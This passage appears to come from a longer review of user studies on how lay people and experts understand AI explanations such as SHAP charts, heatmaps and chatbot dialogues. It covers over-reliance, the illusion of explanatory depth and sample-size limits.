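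That condition is difficult to meet for heatmaps. A heatmap doesn't show what the model responded to in the highlighted area, and a language model given only the heatmap has no access to that information. In the circuit-board example, GPT-5.6 Sol properly warned that the heatmap showed where the model had detected something unusual but not why. A more fluent explanation about a missing component might have earned higher ratings, but it would have been a guess.

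## Do experts read these explanations better than lay people?

In Rago and colleagues' study, lay participants felt they understood explanations written in sentences better than a bar chart, but medical students did not. Any expertise behind this difference may be medical, since the students were training to be experts in disease and many had probably never studied how a model turns symptoms into a risk score.

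### Expert in what?

Dwiyanti, Wibisono and Nambo (2025), in *ContextualSHAP*, trained a model to predict liver disease from blood tests. One patient had a level of 324 for AST, an enzyme. The model estimated this patient's risk at 0.76, and a SHAP chart attributed +0.30 of that to AST.

A reader can be an expert in medicine and a lay person in machine learning, or the reverse. A doctor knows that an AST level of 324 is far above normal, and that muscles also contain AST, so an injury could raise it in someone with a healthy liver. But she may think that the risk would fall by 0.30 if treatment brought AST back to normal. A programmer who knows SHAP would avoid this mistake, because the 0.30 is measured from the model's average prediction and depends on the comparison group. He might also worry that the data covered only 608 people, fewer than 60 of them with liver disease. But he might not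 notice if someone had mistyped the AST level.

Reading charts is a separate skill that comes with practice. The chart was a waterfall plot, in which each bar starts where the previous one ended. An accountant who uses such plots for budgets could follow the layout without knowing anything about livers or machine learning.

### Data scientists and a planted error

In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues used faulty data to test how well people who build models for a living read these charts. The researchers trained models on 1994 American census records to predict whether someone earns over $50,000. For some of the high earners, they replaced the person's age with 38, the average, as a careless analyst might do to fill in missing values. This made the predictions spike at age 38.

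Eleven data scientists at a large technology company explored the data and a model. Six used a generalised additive model, which adds up a separate curve for each input feature, so people can look at each curve directly. The other five used SHAP charts of a more complex model. Only 4 of the 11 expressed doubt about the spike. One of the other seven said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." On average, participants noticed 2.5 of six problems but rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

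Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with experience of machine learning. About half saw charts with the labels rearranged so that the least influential input features appeared the most influential. These people had less confidence in the model but were not significantly less willing to deploy it. Overall, about two-thirds of participants rated the model as more ready than not.

Participants also had a tutorial, but at most 5.6% could accurately describe the score axis on any of the three kinds of chart. This was a demanding test, since people can often use a number they can't define. But around half of the descriptions were wrong, often because participants confused the score with the model's prediction.

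Experience seemed to help. People who had used machine learning for longer did better on multiple-choice questions about the charts and were less willing to deploy the model. They also had less confidence in the explanations and the model, although these correlations (−0.17 and −0.27) are weak. Kaur and colleagues had not planned this analysis, and there were exceptions. The spike worried one participant with two months of experience, while another with four years saw no warning signs in the mislabelled charts.

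### What practitioners expect a score to mean

Some of the confusion comes from the word "importance", which practitioners use for different calculations. *Data scientists don't always ask questions persistently enough*, an article in the Dutch university news outlet Cursor, describes interviews that Dennis Collaris and Hilde Weerts conducted with data scientists. Gradient-based methods measure how much the prediction changes when an input feature changes slightly. Ablation-based methods, which include SHAP, measure how much the prediction changes when the feature's value is removed or replaced with other possible values.

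SHAP and gradient-based methods can give very different numbers. For the lender's applicant with two loans, SHAP gives zero, but a gradient-based method gives −8, the effect of one more loan. A data scientist who expects that effect and gets SHAP's zero could conclude that the model ignores loans. Many of the interviewees had expectations that didn't match what the methods do, and some thought importance was a mixture of both measures.

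Lay people make a similar mistake. In *Evaluating the utility of feature importance visualizations in SHAP*, Collaris, Liang and colleagues (2026) showed SHAP charts about house prices to 546 people recruited online, all with at least a bachelor's degree. When asked how the predicted price would change if an input feature increased, 91% expected a rise or fall based on the chart. SHAP values alone don't show how the prediction would change. For example, the refused applicant's income contributed −2 to the credit score, but a higher income would have raised the score. The researchers suspect that people relied on common sense, such as the idea that more crime lowers house prices.

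People with more knowledge of AI or more familiarity with charts did not benefit more from complex charts, although Collaris and colleagues had expected them to. In the combined data from two experiments, people who reported knowing more about AI found the charts more informative but answered slightly fewer questions correctly.

These were self-reports, which can be a poor measure of expertise. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) recruited data scientists for a different experiment and stopped using their self-rated AI literacy because almost everyone rated it highly. The results from Collaris and colleagues therefore show that people who think they know about AI don't necessarily read SHAP charts better. The results are weaker evidence about people who work with such charts every day.

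### Trusting numbers nobody has explained

*The Who in XAI* (Ehsan, Passi and colleagues, 2024) compared 96 students on a university AI course with 83 people with no knowledge of AI or programming. The groups were similar in age and education. Participants imagined being stranded on another planet and watched videos of three robots fetching food across a field of boulders and a river of lava. The robots made identical moves, but one gave reasons in plain English, one only announced its moves ("I will move right"), and one displayed numbers without labels.

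The numbers were Q-values, the robot's learned estimates of how much future reward each possible move would bring. The robot chose the move with the highest value. Even someone who worked this out couldn't tell from the numbers why one move had a higher value than another.

Participants ranked the robots on five qualities. The AI students found the robot with numbers harder to understand than the one that announced its moves, but they considered it more intelligent. Many assumed that they could use the numbers to find faults, even if they didn't know what the numbers meant. People without an AI background ranked the robot with numbers below the other on every quality except intelligence, where they had no clear preference. Some took their own confusion as evidence that the robot was intelligent, including one who wrote that "because I could not understand" the output, "I deemed it to be intelligent".

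Ehsan and colleagues call this unwarranted faith in numbers and say it was stronger among the AI students. That seems a fair description of the comments, but the students were right that the numbers determined the robot's moves. A separate network produced the English reasons, which were designed to sound like a plausible human explanation. Both groups tended to prefer the robot that gave these reasons. The experiment measured only impressions, so it can't show which group would have been better at predicting the robot's next move.

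### When help gets in the way

Even if experts and novices read a chart equally well, they may need different kinds of help with it. Psychologists call it the expertise reversal effect when help that benefits novices hinders experts. In an experiment published in 1998, Slava Kalyuga, Paul Chandler and John Sweller taught electrical trainees from circuit diagrams. Beginners couldn't make sense of the diagrams alone and learned best with written explanations built into them. More experienced trainees did better without the text because they already knew what it said, so reading it and matching it to the diagram was wasted effort.

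A true reversal requires experts to do worse with the help than without it. If they still benefit, but less than novices do, the help is worth giving to everyone.

Dwiyanti and colleagues asked five lay people and two doctors to rate three versions of the liver-disease charts. One had no text, one had a generic explanation by ChatGPT, and one had an explanation for which ChatGPT also received descriptions of the blood tests and the purpose of the model. These are the average ratings of understandability, from 1 to 5:

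| Group | Chart alone | With generic text | With contextual text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 lay people | 1.55 | 2.64 | 3.28 |
| 2 doctors | 3.25 | 3.90 | 4.20 |

The doctors' ratings rose with each kind of text, so there was no reversal. Dwiyanti and colleagues conclude that lay people benefited most, and their average rose by 1.73 points, compared with 0.95 for the doctors. But the doctors started closer to the top of the scale, and both groups gained about half of the points still available to them.

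With only two doctors, even these averages mean little. The difference between the doctors' ratings of generic and contextual text amounts to three one-point changes among ten answers. The doctors said they valued short, focused text over detail, as the expertise reversal effect would predict. Truss and colleagues had a much larger sample and also found bigger gains in ratings among people who used explainable-AI tools less often. But both studies relied on ratings, so neither shows whether the text improved comprehension.

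In *Explaining AI Without Code*, Abarca, Carvallo and colleagues (2026) tested DashAI, a program that lets people train models without programming. Ten novices and ten experts in machine learning each produced and interpreted three kinds of explanation: a SHAP chart, a ranking of the input features by how much the model's performance fell when their values were shuffled, and a plot of how the prediction changed with a single feature. Novices tended to rate the explanations more highly (p = .082), while experts were more critical of their detail and completeness.

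This could mean that the explanations suited novices better, or that experts noticed real gaps. Since everyone received explanations, the study can't show whether they helped either group. The researchers report that 80% to 100% of participants succeeded at each task, but don't give separate figures for novices and experts.

### What twenty people can settle

Separate figures for experts and novices might not have helped much. On the hardest task in the DashAI study, 16 of 20 people succeeded. Even if all four who failed were novices, so that the experts scored 100% and the novices 60%, the gap would not be statistically significant by a standard test (p = .09).

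Naqvi and colleagues watched 12 expert and 11 novice data scientists explore *Titanic* passenger data with SHAP charts, then asked them ten multiple-choice questions. Novices averaged 80.9% and experts 74.2%, and both groups were very confident. The novices examined every chart closely and often treated SHAP as the truth. The experts skimmed the charts and checked things with their own code, and several blamed SHAP for problems that came from the data or the model.

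These habits might explain why novices scored higher, but the difference may be due to chance. An approximate 95% confidence interval for the novices' advantage, calculated from the reported averages and spreads, runs from −8 to +21 percentage points, so experts could be moderately better than novices or much worse. The novices were also data scientists, most with graduate degrees, so the study provides little evidence about lay people.

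The table shows how large a true difference must be for a study to have an 80% chance of finding it significant. The figures in the last column apply if scores vary about as much as they did in this experiment, with a standard deviation of 17 points.

| People in each group | Difference in standard deviations | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.3 | 22 |
| 64 | 0.5 | 9 |
| 394 | 0.2 | 3 |

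The early image-matching test and the ELIA study found no significant advantage for experts, but both had only about ten people per group. Fewer than one in five studies of that size would detect a true expert advantage of half a standard deviation.

Before claiming that two groups are about equal, researchers should decide the largest difference they would consider unimportant and show that the confidence interval excludes anything larger. To estimate a difference to within 5 points either way, they would need about 90 people per group. Collaris and colleagues calculated that they needed about 288 people to compare three charts, and recruited nearly that many for each experiment. Researchers also need enough real experts, because they would learn little about professional data scientists from a sample of thousands that included only a handful of them.

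### What kind of training helps

None of these studies randomly assigned people to be trained in machine learning, so the experienced participants may have differed in other ways. The best evidence that practice helps comes from the order in which Collaris and colleagues showed their charts. Each person saw two of three types: bar charts, waterfall plots and force plots, which show all the contributions on a single line. In the first experiment, people who started with a force plot did worse than those who started with another chart, but this disadvantage largely disappeared among people who saw the force plot second. A few minutes with an easier chart apparently helped more than the AI knowledge people said they already had.

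Training is most likely to help when it covers the particular explanation, including what a score of zero means and whether the score predicts the effect of a change. Kaur and colleagues' tutorial explained what the scores meant, but few people could describe them afterwards, so readers probably need to practise on examples and find out whether they were right. A general AI course may just make unfamiliar numbers look useful, as it seems to have done for Ehsan and colleagues' students.

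Knowledge of the subject helps people check whether an explanation makes sense in the real world, but they still need to be taught what the scores mean.

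## When does an easy explanation mislead?

People have less reason to check whether they have understood an explanation if it seems easy, whereas those who find it confusing at least know that they need help. The data scientists in Kaur and colleagues' study, for example, noticed fewer than half of the problems in their data but were fairly sure that they understood the charts.

### The illusion of explanatory depth

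In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil reported that people overestimate how well they understand everyday devices. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their procedure. Participants learned a 7-point scale from examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, then rated how well they understood 48 things such as zips and can openers. They wrote step-by-step explanations of how four of these things worked, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. After trying to explain the devices, participants rated their understanding lower than they had at first. Most people know, for example, that the slider on a zip joins two rows of teeth, but struggle to explain how.

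Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth. It is larger for mechanisms than for facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta, which distinguishes it from general overconfidence. One possible reason is that people know when they have named a capital city or listed the steps of a recipe, but not when they have fully explained a mechanism. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests another reason, that people confuse knowing how to use a device with knowing how it works. People may also assume they understand a whole system because they can name its main parts. A reader who recognises every box in a circuit graph could easily assume they understand the whole circuit.

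*Broad effects of shallow understanding* reports that explaining one thing also lowers people's ratings of their knowledge of unrelated things. Some of the drop may therefore be a general loss of confidence, although it is usually interpreted as people discovering specific gaps in their knowledge.

### Testing the illusion on AI explanations

Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, adapted the procedure to SHAP. Participants acted as private lenders and saw a table of 16 loan requests, each with a model's estimate of the risk of default. Red cells marked values that raised the estimate and blue cells marked values that lowered it, with stronger colours for larger contributions. Participants could load more requests or enter their own to see what the model predicted. They then wrote how they thought the model worked, answered eight questions about its predictions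 for new requests, and saw the correct answers.

One group of 40 did this on a video call with a supervisor, and 107 crowd workers did it alone. These are their average ratings of their own understanding, from 1 to 7:

| Stage | Supervised group | Crowd workers |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing predictions only | not measured | 4.33 |
| After exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After describing the model | 3.95 | 4.61 |
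| After answering the questions | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing the correct answers | 3.73 | 3.64 |

The explanations made the crowd workers feel that they understood the model better, but the workers got only 2.66 of the eight questions right on average. The supervised group averaged 2.85, and guessing would average 1.86. The questions were hard because most required choosing the right one of five risk ranges, and a near miss counted as wrong.

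Only the supervised group showed the illusion in its original form, because their ratings fell significantly when they tried to describe the model. The crowd workers spent under four minutes exploring the table, compared with nearly ten for the supervised group, and their ratings dropped only after they saw their results. That drop is weaker evidence, since almost anyone would lower their rating after a poor test score. Chromik and colleagues didn't test how well people predicted without explanations, so the experiment can't show how much the colours helped.

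### Reading what isn't there

Besides overestimating what they know, people can fill the gaps in an explanation with information it doesn't contain. Xuan and colleagues measured this with 200 crowd workers in Britain, nearly 80% of whom had little or no knowledge of machine learning. The models in the study predicted a person's risk of a chronic disease from measurements such as blood glucose and body mass index (BMI).

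Each participant saw four kinds of explanation. A bar chart ranked the input features by their overall importance to the model. A coloured map showed how the prediction for one person would change with two of the features. A counterfactual sentence gave the smallest change to two features that would reverse the prediction. The fourth was the model itself, either an equation or a tree of yes-or-no questions.

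For each explanation, participants judged two statements as "true", "false" or "cannot infer from the explanation". The explanation contained enough information to settle only one of them. With the bar chart, for instance, people could tell which feature was most important, but not whether a higher BMI would raise or lower the predicted risk, because the chart showed only how much each feature mattered.

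| Explanation | Judged stated information correctly | Recognised that information was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Coloured map | 85% | about 24% |
| Bar chart | 68% | about 20% |
| Counterfactual sentence | 53% | 39% |
| The model itself | 50% | about 27% |

The approximate figures come from the coefficients of the researchers' regression. Guessing among three possible answers would be right 33% of the time, so people did worse than chance with three of the explanations. They were strongly inclined to believe that the explanation had settled the matter.

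People most often read too much into the two easiest explanations, although neither was significantly worse for this than the model itself, which people found hardest. The most convincing comparison is between the map and the counterfactual sentence. In both cases, people were asked whether the two measurements shown were the most influential, which neither explanation could settle. The map was much easier to understand than the sentence, but significantly fewer people realised that it left the question open. The bar chart result is harder to interpret, because many people know that a high BMI is linked to diabetes and may have answered from that knowledge.

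People who read too much into the bar chart or the model itself were significantly more confident than those who correctly answered "cannot infer", but there was no significant difference for the other two explanations. Some people may have chosen "cannot infer" only because they were unsure, but the least confident participants chose it only slightly more often than average. People who did well on the stated information were not significantly better at recognising what was missing.

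### Two applicants with the same bar

Over-reading can lead to bad decisions even when every number in a chart is correct. Suppose a lender's score depends only on an applicant's number of open loans, *x*:

score = 60 − (*x* − 4)².

The score is highest at four loans, perhaps because people with fewer have less of a repayment record, while people with more are overstretched. The number of loans is the model's only input feature, so its SHAP contribution is the applicant's score minus the average score of 55.

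| | Applicant with 7 loans | Applicant with 1 loan |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 60 − 3² = 51 | 60 − (−3)² = 51 |
| Contribution of loans | 51 − 55 = −4 | 51 − 55 = −4 |
| Score with one more loan | 60 − 4² = 44 | 60 − (−2)² = 56 |

Both applicants see the same bar of −4. Many people would take it to mean "too many loans", which is right for the first applicant and wrong for the second. If the lender approves scores of 50 or more, both currently qualify, but one more loan would put the first applicant below 50. A gradient would distinguish the two cases, because the slope of the curve, −2(*x* − 4), is −6 at seven loans and +6 at one.

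Chromik and colleagues asked participants to think aloud, and some assumed that a feature's effect always ran in one direction. When they found cases that contradicted this, they called the model illogical.

One remedy is to add a second explanation that covers what the first leaves out, as Xuan, Sokol and colleagues (2025) propose in *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI*. The first applicant could read "with one fewer loan, you would have scored 56", and the second "with one more loan, you would have scored 56". The bar would still show how far each was from the average. The proposal is sensible, but the paper does not test it with users, and two explanations take more effort to read than one.

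### Do pictures persuade by themselves?

A scientific-looking picture may also make people more likely to believe the text beside it. In 2008 David McCabe and Alan Castel had students read short, invented articles about brain research. One made the faulty argument that watching television improves mathematical ability because watching television and doing mathematics activate the same part of the brain. Students thought the reasoning made more sense when the article came with a brain image than with a bar chart or no picture.

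The effect largely disappeared in later experiments. In 2013 Robert Michael and colleagues reported ten replications with nearly 2,000 people. When they combined their results with the original data, the brain image raised ratings by less than a tenth of a point on a four-point scale. In 2015 Diego Fernandez-Duque and colleagues found that irrelevant text about the brain made explanations of psychological findings more convincing, but adding brain images to the text had no further effect.

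Pictures may still influence belief by making it easier to imagine that a claim is true. Eryn Newman and colleagues reported in 2012 that people were more likely to believe a trivia claim, such as one about macadamia nuts, if it came with a related photograph that provided no evidence. *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding* lists moving pictures among four things that might make viewers overestimate what they have learned.

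So there is little reason to think a picture of an AI's insides will convince people just because it looks technical. The clinicians in Kayser and colleagues' experiment even thought the model with heatmaps was less accurate than an equally good model with written explanations. The greater danger is that people will draw a specific wrong conclusion from a picture, as they did with the coloured map.

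### Charts that reveal or hide bias

A clear explanation can also rightly make people more suspicious. *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (Kaufman, Endres and colleagues, 2025) tested charts of a loan model that approved 24% of the men in a test set but only 1.4% of the women. The whole project had 818 participants, most with little or no knowledge of machine learning.

The researchers first compared six existing types of chart. People understood the model much better when a chart directly showed the size and direction of each feature's effect than when they had to infer these from curves or rules. People who understood the model better tended to trust it less (correlation of −0.28), apparently because they were more likely to notice the bias.

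Three further experiments tested whether these differences were causal:

| Change | Comprehension | Perceived bias | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact contributions added to a chart of curves | +0.68 | +0.22 | −0.26 |
| Fairer model, same chart design | −0.16 | −0.33 | +0.44 |
| Same model, pop-up curves instead of a simplified chart | −0.07 | −0.27 | +0.20 |

In one experiment, one version of a chart showed extra curves when people moved the mouse over a feature, while the other had fewer visual elements. The model was equally biased in both versions, and both groups did about equally well on comprehension questions, but people who saw the busier chart perceived less bias and trusted the model more.

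These effects are small. A difference of 0.20 means that, about 56% of the time, a random person who saw the busier chart would trust the model more than a random person who saw the simpler one. The measure of perceived bias is also weak because one question asked whether the model included potentially discriminating factors, so people could react to seeing "sex" on the chart without working out its effect. Some thought even the fairer model was discriminatory. Still, the result suggests that a company could make a biased model seem somewhat fairer by cluttering an accurate chart.

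### How text persuades

An explanation can persuade people even when it contains no information. In an experiment published in 1978, Ellen Langer and colleagues had someone ask to go ahead of people waiting to use a photocopier. When the person had only a few copies to make, saying "because I have to make copies" worked almost as well as giving a real reason. When there were more copies, it worked no better than giving no reason, presumably because people thought harder about the request.

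In 2019 Malin Eiband and colleagues tested a similar idea with an app that recommended food. Each of thirty people received a real explanation, an empty one or none. People reported similar trust with the real and empty explanations. But with about ten people in each group, the experiment could have missed even a large difference. It is better evidence that empty explanations can sound acceptable than that they work as well as real ones.

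Long explanations can also mislead. In 2025 Mark Steyvers and colleagues published experiments in which people read language models' answers to factual questions and estimated how likely each answer was to be correct. People overestimated the models' accuracy when they read the models' usual explanations. Longer explanations made readers more confident, even though the answers were no more accurate. Readers' estimates improved when the researchers reworded the explanations to reflect the model's confidence. The models were much weaker than those of 2026, but readers may be just as likely to mistake length for quality.

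Using a chatbot may also strengthen the illusion of explanatory depth. Aslanov (2025) reported in a conference poster, *Fulfilling Curiosity with AI*, that using ChatGPT widened the gap between how well people thought they could explain something and how they rated the explanation they then gave.

In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) asked 283 people to predict whether university students would graduate or drop out. For each of 15 students, participants made a choice, saw an AI's suggestion and then made a final choice. Some saw no explanation, while others saw attributions presented as coloured highlighting, a bar chart or text.

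When the AI disagreed with a participant's first choice, the odds of switching to its answer were 6.5 times as high with text as with no explanation, and 4.9 times as high with the bar chart. Highlighting had no significant effect. These estimates are very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval for text from 2 to 22. The researchers tested text and bar charts in a later round, with a different AI from the one used for highlighting and no explanation, which might explain part of the difference.

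Switching to the AI's answer helps only if the AI is right. Among people with no experience of AI, those who read text switched in 77% of cases where the AI was right and they were wrong, but also in 73% of cases where they were right and the AI was wrong. The text persuaded them without helping them tell good advice from bad. People with AI experience switched in 51% and 37% of these cases, so they were somewhat more discriminating. Spillner and colleagues examined these subgroups only after seeing the data and didn't test this pattern statistically, but it resembles the result for the clinicians who read X-rays, whom text misled when the advice was wrong.

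Many participants barely read the explanations. In one explanation, the researchers hid an instruction to choose the wrong answer, and 87% of participants missed it. The AI agreed with everyone's first choice in that case, so people had little reason to read on. In general, participants spent about half as long on their final choice when the AI agreed with them.

### When checking is cheap

Over-reliance means accepting an AI's answer even though it is wrong. Several experiments before 2023 found that explanations didn't reduce over-reliance, and some researchers concluded that people are too trusting or lazy to use the explanations. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues argued instead in 2023 that people decide whether checking the AI's answer is worth the effort.

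Suppose an AI is wrong 20% of the time and a person loses 50 cents for each wrong answer they accept. If checking always reveals the error, it saves an average of 0.2 × 50 = 10 cents per answer. Someone who would pay 30 cents to avoid the effort of checking will sensibly accept the AI's answer without looking. An explanation that lowers that amount to 5 cents makes checking worthwhile, but one that lowers it only to 20 cents does not, even if it is accurate and well written.

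Vasconcelos and colleagues tested whether explanations reduce over-reliance on AI in five studies with 731 people, who had to find the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. Some saw the AI's suggested route drawn on the maze, so they could check whether it went through a wall. In difficult mazes, these people accepted fewer wrong answers than people who saw only the suggested exit. In easy mazes the route made little difference, because people could solve the maze themselves. Explanations that took more effort to check were less useful. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when they could earn more by being right.

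The effort of checking may also explain why heatmaps helped the factory workers in Senoner and colleagues' study catch the AI's errors but didn't help the radiologists, who had no faultless picture for comparison. However, the two experiments differed in many other ways.

In 2025, Sunnie Kim and colleagues tested this more directly by studying how 308 people used a language model's answers to factual questions. Explanations made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers. People relied less on incorrect answers when the model provided sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. This also fits the theory. A fluent explanation alone gives readers another reason to agree, but they can check an answer against a source, and they can notice a contradiction without knowing the subject.

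The attributions in Spillner and colleagues' study were easy to read but hard to check. A participant might learn that a student's low grades had influenced the AI's suggestion, but still not know whether that student would drop out. Participants' final choices were right 72% of the time, about as often as if they had always followed the AI. Lay people have a similar problem with a circuit graph or even a simply worded description of an activation, because they can't check either against what the model computed.

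## Does exploring or asking questions correct misunderstandings?

Lay people may understand an explanation better if they can ask questions about it or experiment with the model themselves. This could help because the writer of a fixed explanation has to guess what readers will misunderstand, and experts often guess badly. For example, Zhang, Yang and Li (2023), in *May I Ask a Follow-up Question?*, showed people heatmaps for photographs of animals, and several thought the colours measured body heat. One asked, "So a heat sensor is not required?" Few developers would think to address this in a caption, but someone who hears the question can answer it in a sentence.

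Tim Miller's *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) points out that people can also ask a question without words, by manipulating a picture and getting the answer from how it changes. *Explanations as Dialogues* (2026) argues that researchers should pay more attention to conversation, since many people now use AI mainly by chatting with it. Both kinds of interaction can let people control what they look at, give them more information, or correct a specific mistake. A good conversation does all three, so if it improves understanding, it can be hard to tell which of them helped.

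### Changing the inputs

In *Explaining Decision-Making Algorithms through UI*, Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2019) tested 199 people recruited online, about 70% of whom knew little or nothing about algorithms. A simple model used 15 attributes, such as test scores, to sort applicants to a master's programme into four categories from "strong reject" to "strong accept". Some participants could change any attribute and watch the decision update, while others could only look at fixed examples. Some people in both groups also saw a bar chart of how the weighted attributes added up. A control group saw only a list of the attributes.

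Participants then answered 12 questions, most of which asked them to predict the model's decisions or how a change would affect them. The researchers hid the names of three attributes so that people couldn't rely on common sense for those. These are the averages implied by the researchers' regressions:

| Display | Correct answers out of 12 | Minutes spent |
|---|---|---|
| List of attributes only | 4.6 | 4.8 |
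| Fixed examples | 5.2 | 5.9 |
| Fixed display with bar chart | 6.0 | 7.5 |
| Adjustable profile | 6.9 | 10.0 |
| Adjustable profile with bar chart | 7.5 | 11.9 |

People with adjustable profiles answered about 1.6 more questions correctly than people with fixed displays, and took over four minutes longer. Cheng and colleagues report slightly larger differences, 2.06 questions and 4.75 minutes, apparently because they grouped the control participants with those who saw only fixed examples. Interaction helped people with and without a degree about equally, and none of the displays affected trust in the model.

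Changing one attribute while keeping the others fixed is a good way to find out what it does. But people with adjustable profiles could also see far more cases, so the benefit may have come from the extra information or the extra time. To isolate the effect of choosing the cases, researchers could replay one person's changes to someone else. The paper's description also suggests that people could keep using the display during the quiz, so some may have looked up answers by entering the profile in the question.

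### Talking to an expert

Zhang, Yang and Li's study of conversation had 120 participants, who were students and staff at a university in Singapore. Each participant saw five photographs that three image classifiers had labelled the same way, along with each classifier's explanation. Half saw LIME explanations and half saw Grad-CAM heatmaps. Every participant had to pick the classifier that would be most accurate on new photographs.

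Half of the participants then discussed an example explanation in a text chat, for 15 minutes on average. They thought they were talking to software, but a human expert wrote the replies. The others spent 15 minutes rereading the written material. Everyone then answered the same five questions again.

| Explanation and activity | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| LIME, conversation | 38% | 53% |
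| LIME, reading | 37% | 40% |
| Grad-CAM, conversation | 82% | 92% |
| Grad-CAM, reading | 81% | 79% |

For both types of explanation, conversation improved scores by about 12 percentage points more than reading did, or a little over half a question out of five. Only 16 of the 397 questions people asked were about how to read the picture. Many were more basic, such as what a deep learning model is or whether LIME had classified the animal.

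The test measured a narrow kind of understanding. The researchers deliberately chose photographs for which the most accurate classifier had the most sensible-looking explanation, one that highlighted several distinctive parts of the animal and ignored the background. An expert could teach people in a few minutes to look for this, but the chest X-ray study by Chapagai and colleagues found that a sensible-looking heatmap is often a poor guide to whether a model is right. The conversations also raised people's trust in the explanations, but the researchers did not test whether that trust was justified.

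Human experts are too expensive for most uses, so Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational Explanations*, replaced them with chatbots in a similar experiment with 60 people and four types of heatmap. Averaged over the four types, scores rose by 21 points after talking to a chatbot trained for the task, 8 points after talking to an ordinary one and 2 points after reading. Each combination of heatmap and activity had only five people, so the results for individual heatmaps mean little. Both chatbots used LLaVa-1.5, a model far weaker than those of 2026, but their mistakes are still a concern. Human raters judged about one in six of the trained chatbot's sampled answers factually wrong, and lay people who need to ask what a heatmap is are unlikely to notice such errors.

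### The same explanations in a chat window

In the experiments with heatmaps, people who had a conversation also got information that the others didn't. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) came closer to isolating the effect of the chat format. Its 306 participants decided whether ten loan applicants were creditworthy. They made a first choice, saw an AI's answer and then made a final choice. The AI was right 70% of the time.

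One group saw only the AI's answer. Four others could use the same five explanation methods, including SHAP and a tool for trying different inputs. One of these four groups used a dashboard and chose a method from its tabs. Two used chatbots with menus of questions, and one of these chatbots also brought up the factors that participants had given as reasons for their first choice. The last group could type any question to a chatbot based on GPT-4.

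| Group | Switched to the AI's answer after disagreeing | Kept a correct answer when the AI was wrong | Final accuracy | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 31% | 57% | 62% | 22 |
| Dashboard | 57% | 29% | 65% | 34 |
| Menu chatbot | 58% | 23% | 67% | 52 |
| Menu chatbot using people's own reasons | 57% | 26% | 64% | 45 |
| GPT-4 chatbot | 57% | 11% | 63% | 62 |

The differences in accuracy were not significant, and every group would have done better by always following the AI. According to the paper's abstract, the chat format improved understanding, but the paper's tests found no significant difference between the dashboard and the menu chatbots. The factors that the GPT-4 group named as important matched the model's SHAP ranking significantly less well than those named by the other groups with explanations. This is an indirect measure of understanding, because participants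 were naming the factors behind their own decisions.

He and colleagues conclude that the GPT-4 chatbot made over-reliance worse, probably by strengthening the illusion of explanatory depth. The 11% figure seems to support this, but it is hard to take literally because it would mean that people gave up 89% of their correct answers when the AI was wrong, yet accepted the AI's answer only 48% of the time when it was right and they were wrong. The figure may be so low because the calculation counted people who never faced such a case as zero. In all four groups with explanations, people switched to the AI's answer in 57% or 58% of disagreements, compared with 31% in the group without. It is safer to conclude that the explanations persuaded people about equally in every format, and that the conversations took much longer without clearly improving understanding.

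### Leaky explanations

More explanations may not help someone who has already misread the first one. Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) investigated this in *Explanation Navigator*, after an earlier study by Xuan and colleagues found that people read too much into simple charts. The researchers interviewed nine people with no training in machine learning about an applicant called Alex, who had asked for a higher credit card limit. A neural network gave Alex a score of 31, and he needed 50.

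The participants saw three explanations, one at a time. The first was a SHAP chart, and the second was a counterfactual, which gave the smallest changes that would get Alex approved. The third was a set of curves, each showing how Alex's score would change if one feature varied and the rest stayed the same. They answered questions about which features had mattered most, whether a particular feature had helped or hurt, what would happen if it increased, and what Alex could change to reach 50. No single explanation contained all four answers.

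Participants usually read correctly what an explanation showed. When it didn't contain the answer, they rarely noticed and instead made an assumption about how the explanation worked. Four of the nine used the SHAP chart to infer which way a feature should change. Seven assumed the features in the counterfactual were the most important. All nine tried to rank the features by the steepness or shape of the curves.

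The lender's model from earlier shows why a curve's steepness is a poor guide to how much a factor contributes. The curve for loans falls by 8 points per loan, while the curve for income rises by only half a point per thousand euros. But for someone who earns 100,000 euros and has two loans, the loans contribute nothing, because two is the average. Income contributes 0.5 × (100 − 40) = 30 points, because the average income is 40,000 euros.

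Xuan and colleagues call such explanations leaky, borrowing a programmers' term for simplifications that fail when someone needs to know the details they hide. Whether an explanation is leaky depends on the question. Alex can safely use the curves to see what would happen if he had fewer loans, but he needs to know how the software produced them to realise that they don't rank the features.

The participants then saw all three explanations together, so every answer was on the screen, but many still relied on their favourite explanation. One had ranked the features using the curves, saw that the SHAP chart seemed to agree, and took this as proof that the curves could be used that way. Another found the SHAP chart confusing and ignored it.

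An ordinary chatbot did little better. It answered each question with a suitable explanation but never pointed out that the first explanation didn't contain the answer. Even after reading the chart that ranked the features, one participant insisted on using the curves. Nine interviews are enough to show how such mistakes can persist, but too few to estimate how often a chatbot like this would fail to correct them.

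### Naming the mistaken belief

Teachers face the same problem when students arrive with wrong ideas about science. *Debunking myths in medical education* explains that learners need to examine what is wrong with their own ideas, not just receive correct information. A refutation text helps them do this by stating the mistaken belief, saying that it is false and explaining what is true. For the curves, it might read: "You may think the steepest curve shows the most important feature. It doesn't, because each curve shows only what would happen if that feature changed. The bar chart shows what mattered most for this score."

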